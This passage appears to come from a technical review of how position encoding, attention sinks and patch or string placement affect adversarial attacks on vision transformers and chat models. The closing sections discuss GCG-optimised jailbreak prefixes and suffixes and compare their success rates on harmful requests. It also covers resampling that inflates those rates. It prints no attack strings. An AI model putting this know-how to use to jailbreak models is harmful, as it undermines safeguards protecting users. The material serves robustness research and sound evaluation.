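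He and Xing bound the generalisation gap using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can match random labels. A coin toss labels each training prompt +1 or −1, and the complexity is how closely the outputs of the best-matching model in the family fit these labels, averaged over many rounds of tosses. A family that can match random labels well can also fit accidents of its training data, so its performance on that data is a poor guide to its performance on new prompts. Adversarial Rademacher complexity applies the same idea to the losses after the worst permitted perturbation.

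With m training prompts, position encoding adds a term to the bound on this complexity. Without an attack, the term is

C√d/√m,

and with an attack it is

C(√d + ε)/√m.

He and Xing assume a limit, C, on how much position encoding can change the linear rule that the model applies to the query. When they compare how much position encoding hurts with and without an attack, they leave out a factor that multiplies every term in the full bound under attack.

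The extra term doesn't depend on t, so adding examples to the prompt doesn't reduce it, whereas the rest of the bound shrinks as t grows. The extra term also increases with ε. He and Xing therefore conclude that trainable position encoding widens the generalisation gap, and widens it more under attack.

The proof doesn't establish this conclusion. An upper bound limits how large the gap can be, but the actual gap may be much smaller. If the bound is 2 without position encoding and 3 with it, the actual gap could still be 1.5 without it and 1.2 with it. He and Xing also obtain their bound by adding a non-negative term for position encoding, which can't lower the bound, whatever the encoding does in practice.

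Their simulation measures actual gaps. They trained the model on 309 prompts with d = 5 and tested it on 9,991 new tasks, repeating each experiment with six random seeds. These are the average gaps without an attack for half of the ten prompt lengths:

| Examples in prompt | No position encoding | Trainable encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 1.50 |
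| 15 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

At all ten lengths, the gap was larger with trainable encoding than with no encoding, by 0.10 to 0.40. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the unexpectedly high value for rotary encoding at 20 examples shows that the averages are still quite noisy.

The models in this simulation learned the task poorly. Under He and Xing's assumptions, a model that always answered zero would have an average squared error of 1. The error on new prompts is at least as large as the gap, so all three versions had errors above 1 with up to 15 examples. Five independent examples are enough to calculate the rule exactly, because there are five unknowns and no noise. The simulation therefore mainly shows how much a model overfits when it has only 309 training prompts.

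He and Xing compared models with and without trainable encoding under attack at only one strength, ε = 0.02. The gap was again larger with the encoding. But the claim that an attack magnifies the difference is hard to test at this strength. With d = 5, √d is 2.24, so raising ε from 0 to 0.02 increases the extra term by less than 1%. At ε = 0.3, the formula predicts a 13% increase, which would be easier to detect. They found larger gaps under stronger attacks, but they don't report a comparison with and without position encoding at those strengths.

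There are other reasons not to apply the result to large language models. The perplexity of Luo and colleagues' RoBERTa without position embeddings shows that word order matters in language, so position encoding can improve performance as well as add parameters to overfit. The extra term also shrinks with more training data, and would be about 57 times smaller with a million training prompts instead of 309 if C stayed the same. He and Xing describe freely trainable encoding as a worst case, and leave deeper models and more complicated tasks to future work.

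### What rotary encoding removes and leaves

Rotary encoding adds no position vectors to the input. In the first layer, the attention score becomes

xᵢ W_Q R(j − i) W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ,

where R(j − i) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The position-to-position term disappears, and so do the two mixed terms. Position now affects the score only by changing how the two tokens' vectors combine.

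A rotary model can still favour certain distances regardless of the tokens. If all token vectors share a common part c, the score contains the term c W_Q R(j − i) W_Kᵀ cᵀ, which is the same for any pair of tokens at distance j − i. This term can't favour a particular absolute position, such as position 40.

Because only the distances between tokens matter, shifting the whole input should change nothing except rounding errors. Marro and colleagues shifted their three sentences in Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral, and the effect was negligible. This confirms what the formula implies, but it isn't evidence that these models resist attacks.

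Learned position embeddings could help explain earlier results only for models that use them. Sinha and colleagues list BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT as using learned embeddings, and GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and PaLM as using rotary encoding. Song and colleagues' trigger words for BERT could therefore work partly because of particular position numbers. This can't explain the success of the jailbreak suffixes for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, because those models use rotary encoding.

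Those suffixes can still depend on position in other ways. A suffix right before the closing template tokens stays at the same distance from them however long the request is. If an attacker moves it in front of a 60-token request, that distance grows by 60, which changes the attention scores between the suffix and the template tokens. The suffix also can no longer attend to the request, regardless of the position encoding.

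## The first token and the start of the sequence

Even in a rotary model, the causal mask makes the first position special. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, point out that the first token attends only to itself, so its vectors are the same whatever text follows. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to.

In trained models, the first token usually becomes an attention sink. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention on average. The share of such heads in a model is its sink rate. On ordinary text, the sink rate was 99% for Llama 3 8B and 77% for GPT2-XL. On random tokens, it was still 91% and 70%, so a sink can form without meaningful text.

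### Why attention collects on one token

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. According to a common explanation in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the spare attention collects on tokens that contain little information. In causal language models these are mostly the first tokens and delimiters, in BERT they are special tokens such as sentence separators, and in vision transformers they are background patches.

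Attention to a token has little effect if the token's value vector is short. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the lengths of these vectors for a 15-token sentence in Qwen3-4B. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.46, and the others ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. If a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token and 5% on a token whose value vector has length 4, the length of its output is at most 0.95 × 0.46 + 0.05 × 4, or about 0.64. The model adds this output to the attending token's existing vector, so the head changes that vector very little.

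Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the start token, a special token that many models place before the text. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

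Gu and colleagues tested the role of softmax by training models with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one. No attention sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters.

### How a model identifies the first position

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace the sink in Llama models to the difference between averaging one vector and averaging many. They use a simplified model in which all value vectors have length one and share a common direction to some degree, α. If a token's attention weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of its attention output is

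α² + (1 − α²) Σ pᵢ².

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so the result is 1. For a token that attends equally to ten tokens, Σ pᵢ² is 0.1, so the result is 0.325 when α² = 0.25. Averaging shortens the output because the parts of the vectors that differ partly cancel.

Real models show the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B without its start token, the length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward layers then amplify the difference. Within two layers, the first token has a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is, and attention heads in later layers attend to that token.

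Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues that supports this account. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into a sink. Gu and colleagues made the opposite change, training a model in which the first five tokens could all attend to one another. The sink then appeared among all five tokens instead of only at the first.

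If every token in the input is the same, a model without position embeddings at the input computes the same vector at every position, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector. On such inputs, Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of zero in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which all use rotary encoding. GPT2-XL, which has learned position embeddings, had a rate of 62%.

In the small version of GPT-2, the attention sink depends almost entirely on position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran the model on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position. Setting the first token's embedding to zero barely changed this (56.1%), but replacing the first position embedding with the second reduced it to 1.7%.

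The first token could still attend only to itself, so the causal mask alone doesn't produce a strong sink in GPT-2. When Sinha and colleagues shifted every token, they removed the first position embedding from the input, which may also explain part of the damage. Leaving the first token in place restores that embedding. Other architectures must form sinks differently, since Ran-Milo and colleagues cite models that have them without any position encoding.

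### How sinks limit mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep tokens from mixing too much. After many layers of averaging, or over a long text, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model loses the differences between them. A head that attends mostly to a sink mixes very little into each token's vector.

They measure mixing by how much the final vector of one token changes when the input vector of another changes slightly. The change can travel along many paths, through a different token at each layer. For a model with L layers, their upper bound on the effect is

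Cᴸ Σ (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_L), summed over all paths between the two tokens.

Each a is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus an extra term if the path stays at the same token. C limits how much any layer can magnify a change.

If a path has two steps, each with a weight of 0.3, the product of the weights is 0.09. If a sink takes 90% of the attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, each step's weight falls to 0.03 and the product falls to 0.0009, a hundredth of what it was. A change to one word then spreads much less. However, the bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can also change them, and the actual effect may be far below the bound.

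To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which kept the number of tokens the same. They compared Gemma 7B's vectors before and after the change at every layer. The change affected the vectors much more when the input had no start token.

This experiment used one pair of texts, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Removing the start token can also disrupt a model that relies on it, which might make the model more sensitive for reasons unrelated to mixing.

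The bound suggests that larger models and models trained on longer texts should form stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues tested the effect of text length by training models of about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each. Almost no sinks formed with training texts of 128 tokens, and they became much more common with longer texts. The models had similar validation losses, so the difference probably isn't due to some models learning less.

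The evidence on model size is less clear. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the start token more than 80% of their attention, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five families and found stronger sinks in larger models only in Pythia. They used the 30% threshold, which nearly every head in Llama 3 8B exceeds, so their measure could rise only slightly in larger models of that family.

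Sinks may also be only one way to limit mixing. Gated attention lets the model scale down a head's output directly, so the head can contribute almost nothing without a sink. When Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters, gated attention reduced the sink rate from 54% to 0.5% at one learning rate and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.6. A model with such an alternative evidently doesn't need sinks to perform well.

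### Removing or repeating the start token

A model that relies on its start token can fail badly without it. Barbero and colleagues measured this by training models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with and without a fixed start token. Peng and colleagues removed the start token from published models. The losses below measure how badly each model predicts the next token, but they come from different texts, so only those in the same row are comparable:

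| Model | Sink rate with start token (%) | Sink rate without (%) | Loss with | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, start token always first in training | 90.84 | 0.05 | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Small model, no fixed start token in training | 65.10 | 65.15 | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In the first row, the increase in loss raises perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. Removing one meaningless token disrupted predictions throughout the text. The model in the second row had learned to use whichever token came first, so the removal did not make its predictions worse.

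In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink disappeared only in the first two layers and then re-formed on the new first token, and loss rose slightly. In Mistral, the sink disappeared almost entirely, yet loss fell slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can't attend as far back as the start token, so the model had to learn to work without it.

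The Mistral result means losing a sink isn't necessarily harmful. The model in the first row might therefore have failed partly because its training never included a text without the start token.

Adding tokens at the start can also worsen a model's predictions. When Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B eight copies of the start token instead of one, its loss on the text rose from 2.66 to 2.93. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 3.22 to 3.92. The loss excluded the repeated tokens, so the increase came from worse predictions for the unchanged text.

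An attention sink may weaken a perturbation elsewhere in the text by limiting how far its effect spreads, but a perturbation that displaces or removes the sink token may affect every later token. Choosing a particular word for the first position doesn't necessarily help an attacker much, because models such as Llama turn almost any first token into nearly the same vector.

### A fixed token at chosen positions

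While these tests changed the start of the input after training, Fu and colleagues changed it during training, using a method from Gu and colleagues. They put the same special token at a chosen position in every training text, then checked which token had become the sink.

When the fixed token was in the second position, it took over the sink from the first token. When it was at least about 16 tokens from the start, the first token kept the sink. The sink in these models therefore depends on both token identity and position, since a more suitable token can take it from the first position, but only when that token is near the start.

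One possible reason is that a fixed token is the same in every text, which makes it easy for the model to recognise and give a short value vector. But the tokens before it can't attend to it, which affects one token when it is in second place and 15 when it is in 16th. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The results also don't show that an attacker could move the sink in a trained model by inserting one token near the start. The models were trained with the fixed token always in the same place, which wouldn't be true of an attacker's token.

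### The displaced first token

Suppose an experimenter puts a ten-token string in front of every input, and the rate of wrong answers rises from 5% to 60%. The string's wording may have caused the rise, but so may changes in position. If the model has no start token, the string's first token becomes the attention sink, and the token that used to be first now attends to the ten tokens before it. The original text also moves by ten positions, which changes its input vectors if the model uses learned position embeddings. Comparing the attacked inputs with the originals can't separate these changes from the effect of the wording, so the experimenter may attribute a positional effect to the wording.

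The problem is worst if the string goes before a start token that the model relies on. Almost any string there might cause errors, judging by the 120-million-parameter model's loss without its start token.

An attacker's string can displace the first token in some systems but not others. Peng and colleagues note that Llama and Mistral begin every sequence with a start token, while Qwen and Pythia don't. In chat systems, template tokens normally come before the user's message, so the user's text isn't first. Wallace and colleagues also put their film-review triggers at the front, but they attacked an LSTM without attention, so no attention sink was involved.

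To control for displacement, the experimenter should keep the start token in first place and insert the string right after it. In a second version of each input, neutral text with the same number of tokens goes in the same place. If the model has no start token, the original first token can stay at the front of both versions instead. The invented results might look like this:

| Input | Wrong answers (%) |
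|---|---|
| Start token, original text | 5 |
| Start token, ten neutral tokens, original text | 25 |
| Start token, ten-token string, original text | 45 |

The input with the string and the input with neutral text have the same first token, the same length and the original text at the same positions. Inserting neutral text raises the rate of wrong answers by 20 percentage points, and using the string instead raises it by another 20. Moving the string from before the start token to after it lowers the rate from 60% to 45%. This 15-point drop doesn't measure only the effect of displacing the start token, because the string also moved by one position. Testing the neutral text before and after the start token would show the effect of displacement without the string.

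The neutral text should consist of ordinary, varied sentences unrelated to the task. Repeating one token isn't neutral, because repetition can disperse the attention sink in a rotary model, and eight copies of the start token made Llama's predictions worse. The experimenter should also try several neutral texts, because the content of any one might affect the answers.

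## Adversarial patches moved across an image

An adversarial patch replaces pixels, so an experimenter can move it across an image without shifting anything else, whereas inserting a string at the front of a prompt shifts all the text after it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) moved patches across images given to vision transformers and convolutional networks.

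### One tile out of 196

The transformers were two sizes of DeiT, a model family designed to need less training data. DeiT cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 14 rows of 14 tiles, so each tile is 16 pixels wide and covers 0.5% of the image.

Published transformers and ResNets differ in training as well as architecture, and training can greatly affect how often a patch fools a model. In a side experiment on small images, adding group normalisation to a ResNet-18 raised the fooling rate of a patch attack from 51.3% to 71.1%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Gu, Tresp and Qin therefore trained two ResNets with the same settings as the DeiT models. DeiT-small and ResNet50 are closely matched, with 22 and 25 million parameters and accuracies of 79.9% and 78.8%. DeiT-tiny and ResNet18 differ more in size (5 and 12 million parameters).

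The attack fills one tile with random noise, then changes its pixels over 10,000 steps to make the correct label less likely. It computes a new patch for each image and position. The ResNets have no tiles, but the patches covered the same squares. For comparison, the researchers damaged randomly chosen tiles with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur. These are the fooling rates in per cent, counting only images that both models in a pair classified correctly without any change:

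| Model | 32 corrupted tiles | 96 corrupted tiles | All tiles corrupted | 1 adversarial tile | 2 adversarial tiles | 4 adversarial tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |

One adversarial tile fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, twice as often as it fooled ResNet50, although ordinary corruption affected DeiT-small less. Corrupting 32 tiles fooled DeiT-small on only 1.8% of images, so the 61.5% must come from the patch's content rather than from covering part of the picture.

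Other comparisons show a smaller difference between the architectures. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) tested published models, whose training was not matched, by attacking the most sensitive tile in each of 300 images. Accuracy fell to 17.3% for a DeiT, 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101. With 300 images, the gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is within sampling error. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that DeiTs and ResNets resist patches about equally well after similar training.

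Patch size also affects robustness. Joshi and colleagues found that transformers were at least as robust as ResNets when each patch was smaller than a tile.

### How one tile can draw attention

A vision transformer usually predicts the label from a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the image's tiles. If an attacker can push the attention weight on one tile close to 1, that tile's vector largely replaces the information from the others. Gu, Tresp and Qin argue that adversarial patches do this, but that the model gives naturally damaged tiles little weight. The 2026 defence *STRAP-ViT* still explains patch attacks this way.

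To compare DeiT with ResNets, which have no attention weights, the researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the score for the correct label. The attacked tile contained the most influential pixel in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet50. On DeiT-small, it accounted for 2.0% of the total influence, about four times an average tile's share. These results partly support the argument, but 98% of the influence on DeiT-small lay outside the attacked tile. They also don't show how close the attention weights came to 1, because the researchers measured pixel influence rather than attention.

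Changing the attention gives better evidence. Gu, Tresp and Qin divided the attention scores by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. If the attacked tile scores 8 and the other 196 tokens (195 tiles and the class token) each score 0, the attacked tile gets 94% of the attention. With T = 2, its score falls to 4 and its share to 22%. In their tests, this smoothing made the transformers harder to fool and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images.

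MLP-Mixer also cuts images into tiles but has no attention. One adversarial tile fooled it on 31.4% of images, close to ResNet50's 30.6%, so the tile grid alone doesn't seem to explain DeiT's higher rate.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, worked out when one token can capture nearly all the attention in a simplified model. A smaller change is enough under three conditions:

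- The matrices that produce queries and keys have large singular values, so they magnify small changes.
- The vectors have many dimensions, over which small changes add up.
- The inputs have an average far from zero, which puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another. Moving one key towards the queries then brings it closer to all of them at once.

Trained models appear to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices was 61, compared with 0.8 before training. But the conditions don't predict which model is more vulnerable to attack. DeiT-B had a larger value, 175, yet kept 13.1% accuracy under an attack that left ViT-B with 0.1%.

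### The position map and its control

Gu, Tresp and Qin also mapped the fooling rate at each of the 196 positions. The rates were similar across the image for both DeiT models, but highest near the centre for both ResNets.

Most ImageNet pictures have the main object in the middle, where photographers tend to put it. A patch at the centre might therefore work better on a ResNet simply because it covers or borders the object. To test this, the researchers selected one set of images with the main object in a corner and another with it exactly in the centre.

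They attacked ResNet18 on the images with objects in the corners, and the fooling rate was still highest with the patch at the centre. They attacked DeiT-tiny on the images with centred objects, and the rates were still nearly even across patch positions. The object's location therefore doesn't explain either pattern, and they attribute the difference between the models to architecture.

They suggest that central pixels affect more of a ResNet's neurons. For example, when a 3-by-3 filter moves across an image one pixel at a time, an interior pixel contributes to nine outputs and a corner pixel to only four. Differences like this can build up over many layers. In a vision transformer, every tile can interact with every other tile from the first layer on.

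The control doesn't rule out an effect of the training images, because all four models were trained on ImageNet, with its centred objects. A ResNet may learn to rely on the centre and still do so when the object is elsewhere. DeiT was trained on the same images and didn't develop this pattern, so architecture must also have some effect.

Lovisotto and colleagues found the same contrast with 1,000 images and a different attack. Moving the attacked square from the top left corner to the centre lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 3.1% to 2.4%, while DeiT-B's rose from 16.8% to 20.9%. ViT-B's accuracy was already near zero with the square in the corner, so DeiT-B is more informative. One variant of the attack was weaker at the centre, where DeiT-B's accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 19.3% in the corner.

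The patch's position can therefore distort a comparison between models. ResNet50 was 32 percentage points more accurate than DeiT-B with the patch in the corner, but only 10 points more accurate with it in the centre.

### Moving a finished patch

In both of these experiments, the attacker optimised a new patch for each position. An even map means an attacker can find a patch that works almost anywhere, but it doesn't show whether one patch keeps working after a move. Gu, Tresp and Qin tested this by shifting finished patches within the same image. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent, with the rates for unmoved patches from their main experiment in the first row:

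| Shift of the patch | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 30.6 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.27 | 0.06 | 2.54 | 0.22 |
| 16 pixels along one axis | 8.43 | 0.31 | 29.15 | 0.46 |
| 32 pixels along one axis | 4.26 | 0.48 | 18.19 | 0.56 |
| 1 pixel along both axes | 0.21 | 0.08 | 2.11 | 0.15 |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 4.97 | 0.35 | 21.23 | 0.49 |

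Shifting the patch by 16 or 32 pixels puts it exactly over another tile, while shifting it by one pixel makes it straddle a grid line. On DeiT-small, a patch moved by one whole tile worked 31 times as often as one moved by a single pixel.

On DeiT-small, moving the aligned patches one tile cut their success rate from 61.5% to about a seventh of that, so Gu, Tresp and Qin's description of them as "highly effective" is too strong for this model. On DeiT-tiny, the patches kept nearly half their success rate. Rates fell further when the patch moved two tiles instead of one, so success depends on more than alignment.

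The same pattern appeared with patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image. On DeiT-small, the fooling rate was 34.5% after a shift of 16 pixels and 5.25% after a shift of four. ResNet50's rate was about 6% after either shift. Covering that much of the image may cause some errors whatever the patch contains, and a test with patches of plain noise would show how many.

These tile-sized patches also rarely worked on other images, fooling DeiT-small 2.1% of the time and DeiT-tiny 6.4%. On both models, a patch was more likely to work when moved to the next tile of the same image than when moved to a different image.

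### Why the grid line matters

DeiT first turns each tile into a vector. It lists the tile's 768 numbers (16 by 16 pixels in three colours) in a fixed order and multiplies them by a trained matrix, using the same matrix for every tile. Each pixel's weights therefore depend on its position within its tile.

For example, if a tile is four pixels long and has weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 gives a product of 1 + 1 = 2. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right over a black background, the tile contains 0, 1, 0, 1 and the product is −2. If the pattern moves four pixels, it fills the next tile exactly, and that tile's product is 2.

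The same happens in DeiT. If the patch shifts by 16 pixels, it produces the same vector in the next place in the sequence. But a shift of one pixel moves one column of the patch into the neighbouring tile, and almost every pixel is multiplied by different weights.

Even after an aligned move, DeiT adds a different learned position embedding to the covered tile's vector, and the patch hides a different part of the picture. Either change could account for the fall from 61.5% to 8.4%. An experimenter could separate them by giving the newly covered tile the old tile's position embedding.

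The tile grid explains why patches can still work on DeiT after larger shifts. It doesn't explain why patches in general fail after a one-pixel shift, because they also fail on ResNets, which have no tile grid. One likely reason for the difference is that a ResNet's filters mix the patch with the surrounding pixels from the first layer, so moving the patch changes many of its features. DeiT's first step processes each tile separately, so the new surroundings don't affect a patch aligned with the grid until the attention layers.

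### Patches optimised off the grid

Even if a patch fails after a shift, an attacker may be able to find a different patch that works in the new position. When Gu, Tresp and Qin placed patches at random positions and optimised them there, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%.

The weakness therefore depends mostly on the combination of a patch's pixels and their alignment with the grid. A given set of pixels needs a particular alignment to work, but different pixels can work at another alignment.

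Croce and Hein compared the two kinds of position systematically. Their aligned patches each covered one tile, at any of 196 positions. Their unaligned patches were centred where grid lines cross, so each covered a quarter of four tiles, at any of 169 positions. For each image, the attack tried every position briefly, kept the most promising 20% and continued there. These are the accuracies that remained on 1,000 images, in per cent:

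| Model | Training | Aligned patches | Unaligned patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XCiT-S | Ordinary | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| XCiT-S | Adversarial | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 15.3 | 17.4 |

On DeiT-S with ordinary training, aligned patches reached a much higher loss on average, but aligned and unaligned patches both eventually fooled the model on every image. An attacker needs only one successful position per image. If each of 169 positions worked 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work on 99.98% of images. Accuracy at the best position can therefore be zero even when success rates at typical positions differ greatly, so this result is compatible with the lower average rate that Gu, Tresp and Qin found for unaligned patches.

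XCiT-S is a transformer that also uses convolutions and a different form of attention. It was slightly more vulnerable to unaligned patches than to aligned ones, but it resisted patches better overall than DeiT-S or ResNet-50 with ordinary training. A model's vulnerability evidently depends on more than whether it is a transformer.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, removed DeiT-S's higher loss for patches aligned with the grid, even though the training attacks were faint perturbations of the whole image, not patches. For all the adversarially trained models, the loss was highest when the patch was placed where the picture showed features of the correct class, so the best position for a patch depends more on the picture than on the grid.

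### One patch for any position

In the physical world, an attacker who prints a patch can't control how it will line up with the tiles in a photograph. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, therefore trained a generator network to make patches that work on many images at any position. During training, each patch appeared at random positions. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the label that the attacker had chosen. The success rates in per cent were:

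| Width of the patch | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 pixels | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 pixels | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

An 80-pixel patch covers 13% of the image and at least 16 whole tiles wherever it is placed, compared with at least four for a 48-pixel patch. A larger patch may work better because it can repeat useful patterns at several alignments. Shao didn't compare aligned with unaligned positions, so we can't tell how much the remaining failures depend on the grid.

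The study kept the best-performing patch from 40 rounds of training and doesn't describe a separate set of images for the final test. The reported success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the patch would achieve on new images, and we can't calculate a transfer gap.

Shao's result for Swin transformers conflicts with an earlier one. These models compute attention within small windows, which shift from layer to layer. Gu, Tresp and Qin found them as robust as convolutional networks to one adversarial tile, and suggested that a single tile can't capture attention across the image. In Shao's tests, however, Swin-B was easier to fool than ViT-B/16 at every patch size. Windowed attention may protect only against small patches, since a 48-pixel patch can fill much of a window. Neither study tested this explanation, and the attacks also differed in other ways.

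### Placement in newer studies

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict the even position map. The study also used a generator to make patches for a chosen label. On ViT-B/16, a 32-pixel patch succeeded on 96.7% of images when placed at the centre and on 2.7% when placed at random positions. On ResNet-50, both rates were about 5%.

But a centred patch also differs from a randomly placed one in its alignment with the model's grid. A 32-pixel patch in the exact centre of a 224-pixel image starts at pixel 96, which is on a grid line in both directions. Only about one random position in 220 is aligned in both directions. The comparison therefore can't show whether ViT-B/16 is more vulnerable to patches at the centre or to patches aligned with the grid.

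Alignment can't explain all the results, because a 64-pixel patch worked better at random positions (87.9%) than at the centre (79.9%), where it is also aligned. The published figures may also contain a copying error, because the results for random 32-pixel patches are identical for two models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16.

An experimenter can separate the effect of location from that of alignment by pasting the same patch at many positions and comparing those on the grid with those off it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) places ten fixed patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Because the patches stay the same, differences between positions can't come from searching for a new patch at each one. But the model is a ResNet-50, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of a tile grid. *Vision Transformers* (2025)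 applies patches made for convolutional object detectors to transformer classifiers, but leaves both placement and a comparison with random noise to future work.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a defence that also uses the grid. It is designed for a system that uses DINOv2, a vision transformer, to find defects or other anomalies from a few normal examples. The defence shifts the whole input by several small amounts, so a perturbation optimised for one alignment no longer matches the tiles. It then takes the median of the results, because a few shifts may leave the perturbation partly aligned and produce extreme values.

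Shifting the image should work best against attackers who optimise a patch at a single alignment. Shao's patches were trained to work at random alignments, so a shift would not move them to one they weren't trained for.

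## Adversarial tokens moved within a prompt

Shao trained patches to work anywhere in an image. Attackers rarely require jailbreak strings to work at any position, and almost always put them at the end of the prompt. When a string is moved to the front, its position numbers change, and its tokens can no longer attend to the request, while the request's tokens can now attend to the string.

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan compared the two places in *Beyond Suffixes*, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and five open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They used GCG to optimise strings placed before the request and strings placed after it, then tested both kinds in both places. A GPT-4 grader scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. These are the success rates in per cent, where "either" means that the string worked in at least one of the two places:

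| Model | Optimised at front, tested at front | Optimised at front, either | Optimised at end, tested at end | Optimised at end, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 2 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Optimising the adversarial string at the front of the prompt worked better on Qwen2.5, while optimising it at the end worked better on Mistral. Allowing a second position raised the success rate from 83% to 99% for strings optimised at the front on Vicuna, but the rate stayed at 94% for those optimised at the end on Mistral.

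### Two attempts instead of one

Part of the rise on Vicuna comes from testing each string in two places, which gives it two chances to succeed, rather than from position itself. If two independent attempts each worked 83% of the time, at least one would work 97% of the time, close to the 99% in the table.

The table also doesn't give the success rate of the moved strings. On Vicuna, the strings failed at the front but worked at the end for 16 requests. They may also have worked at the end for any number of the 83 requests where they worked at the front. Their success rate at the end could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 99%, compared with 83% at the front, so moving them may have lowered or raised it.

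Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the general problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 98%. The numbers come from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts per request and GCG had one. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, whereas an earlier study reported 31% with a single reply. The two studies used different graders, and some requests were hardly harmful, but resampling alone can evidently produce a success rate that makes an attack look strong.

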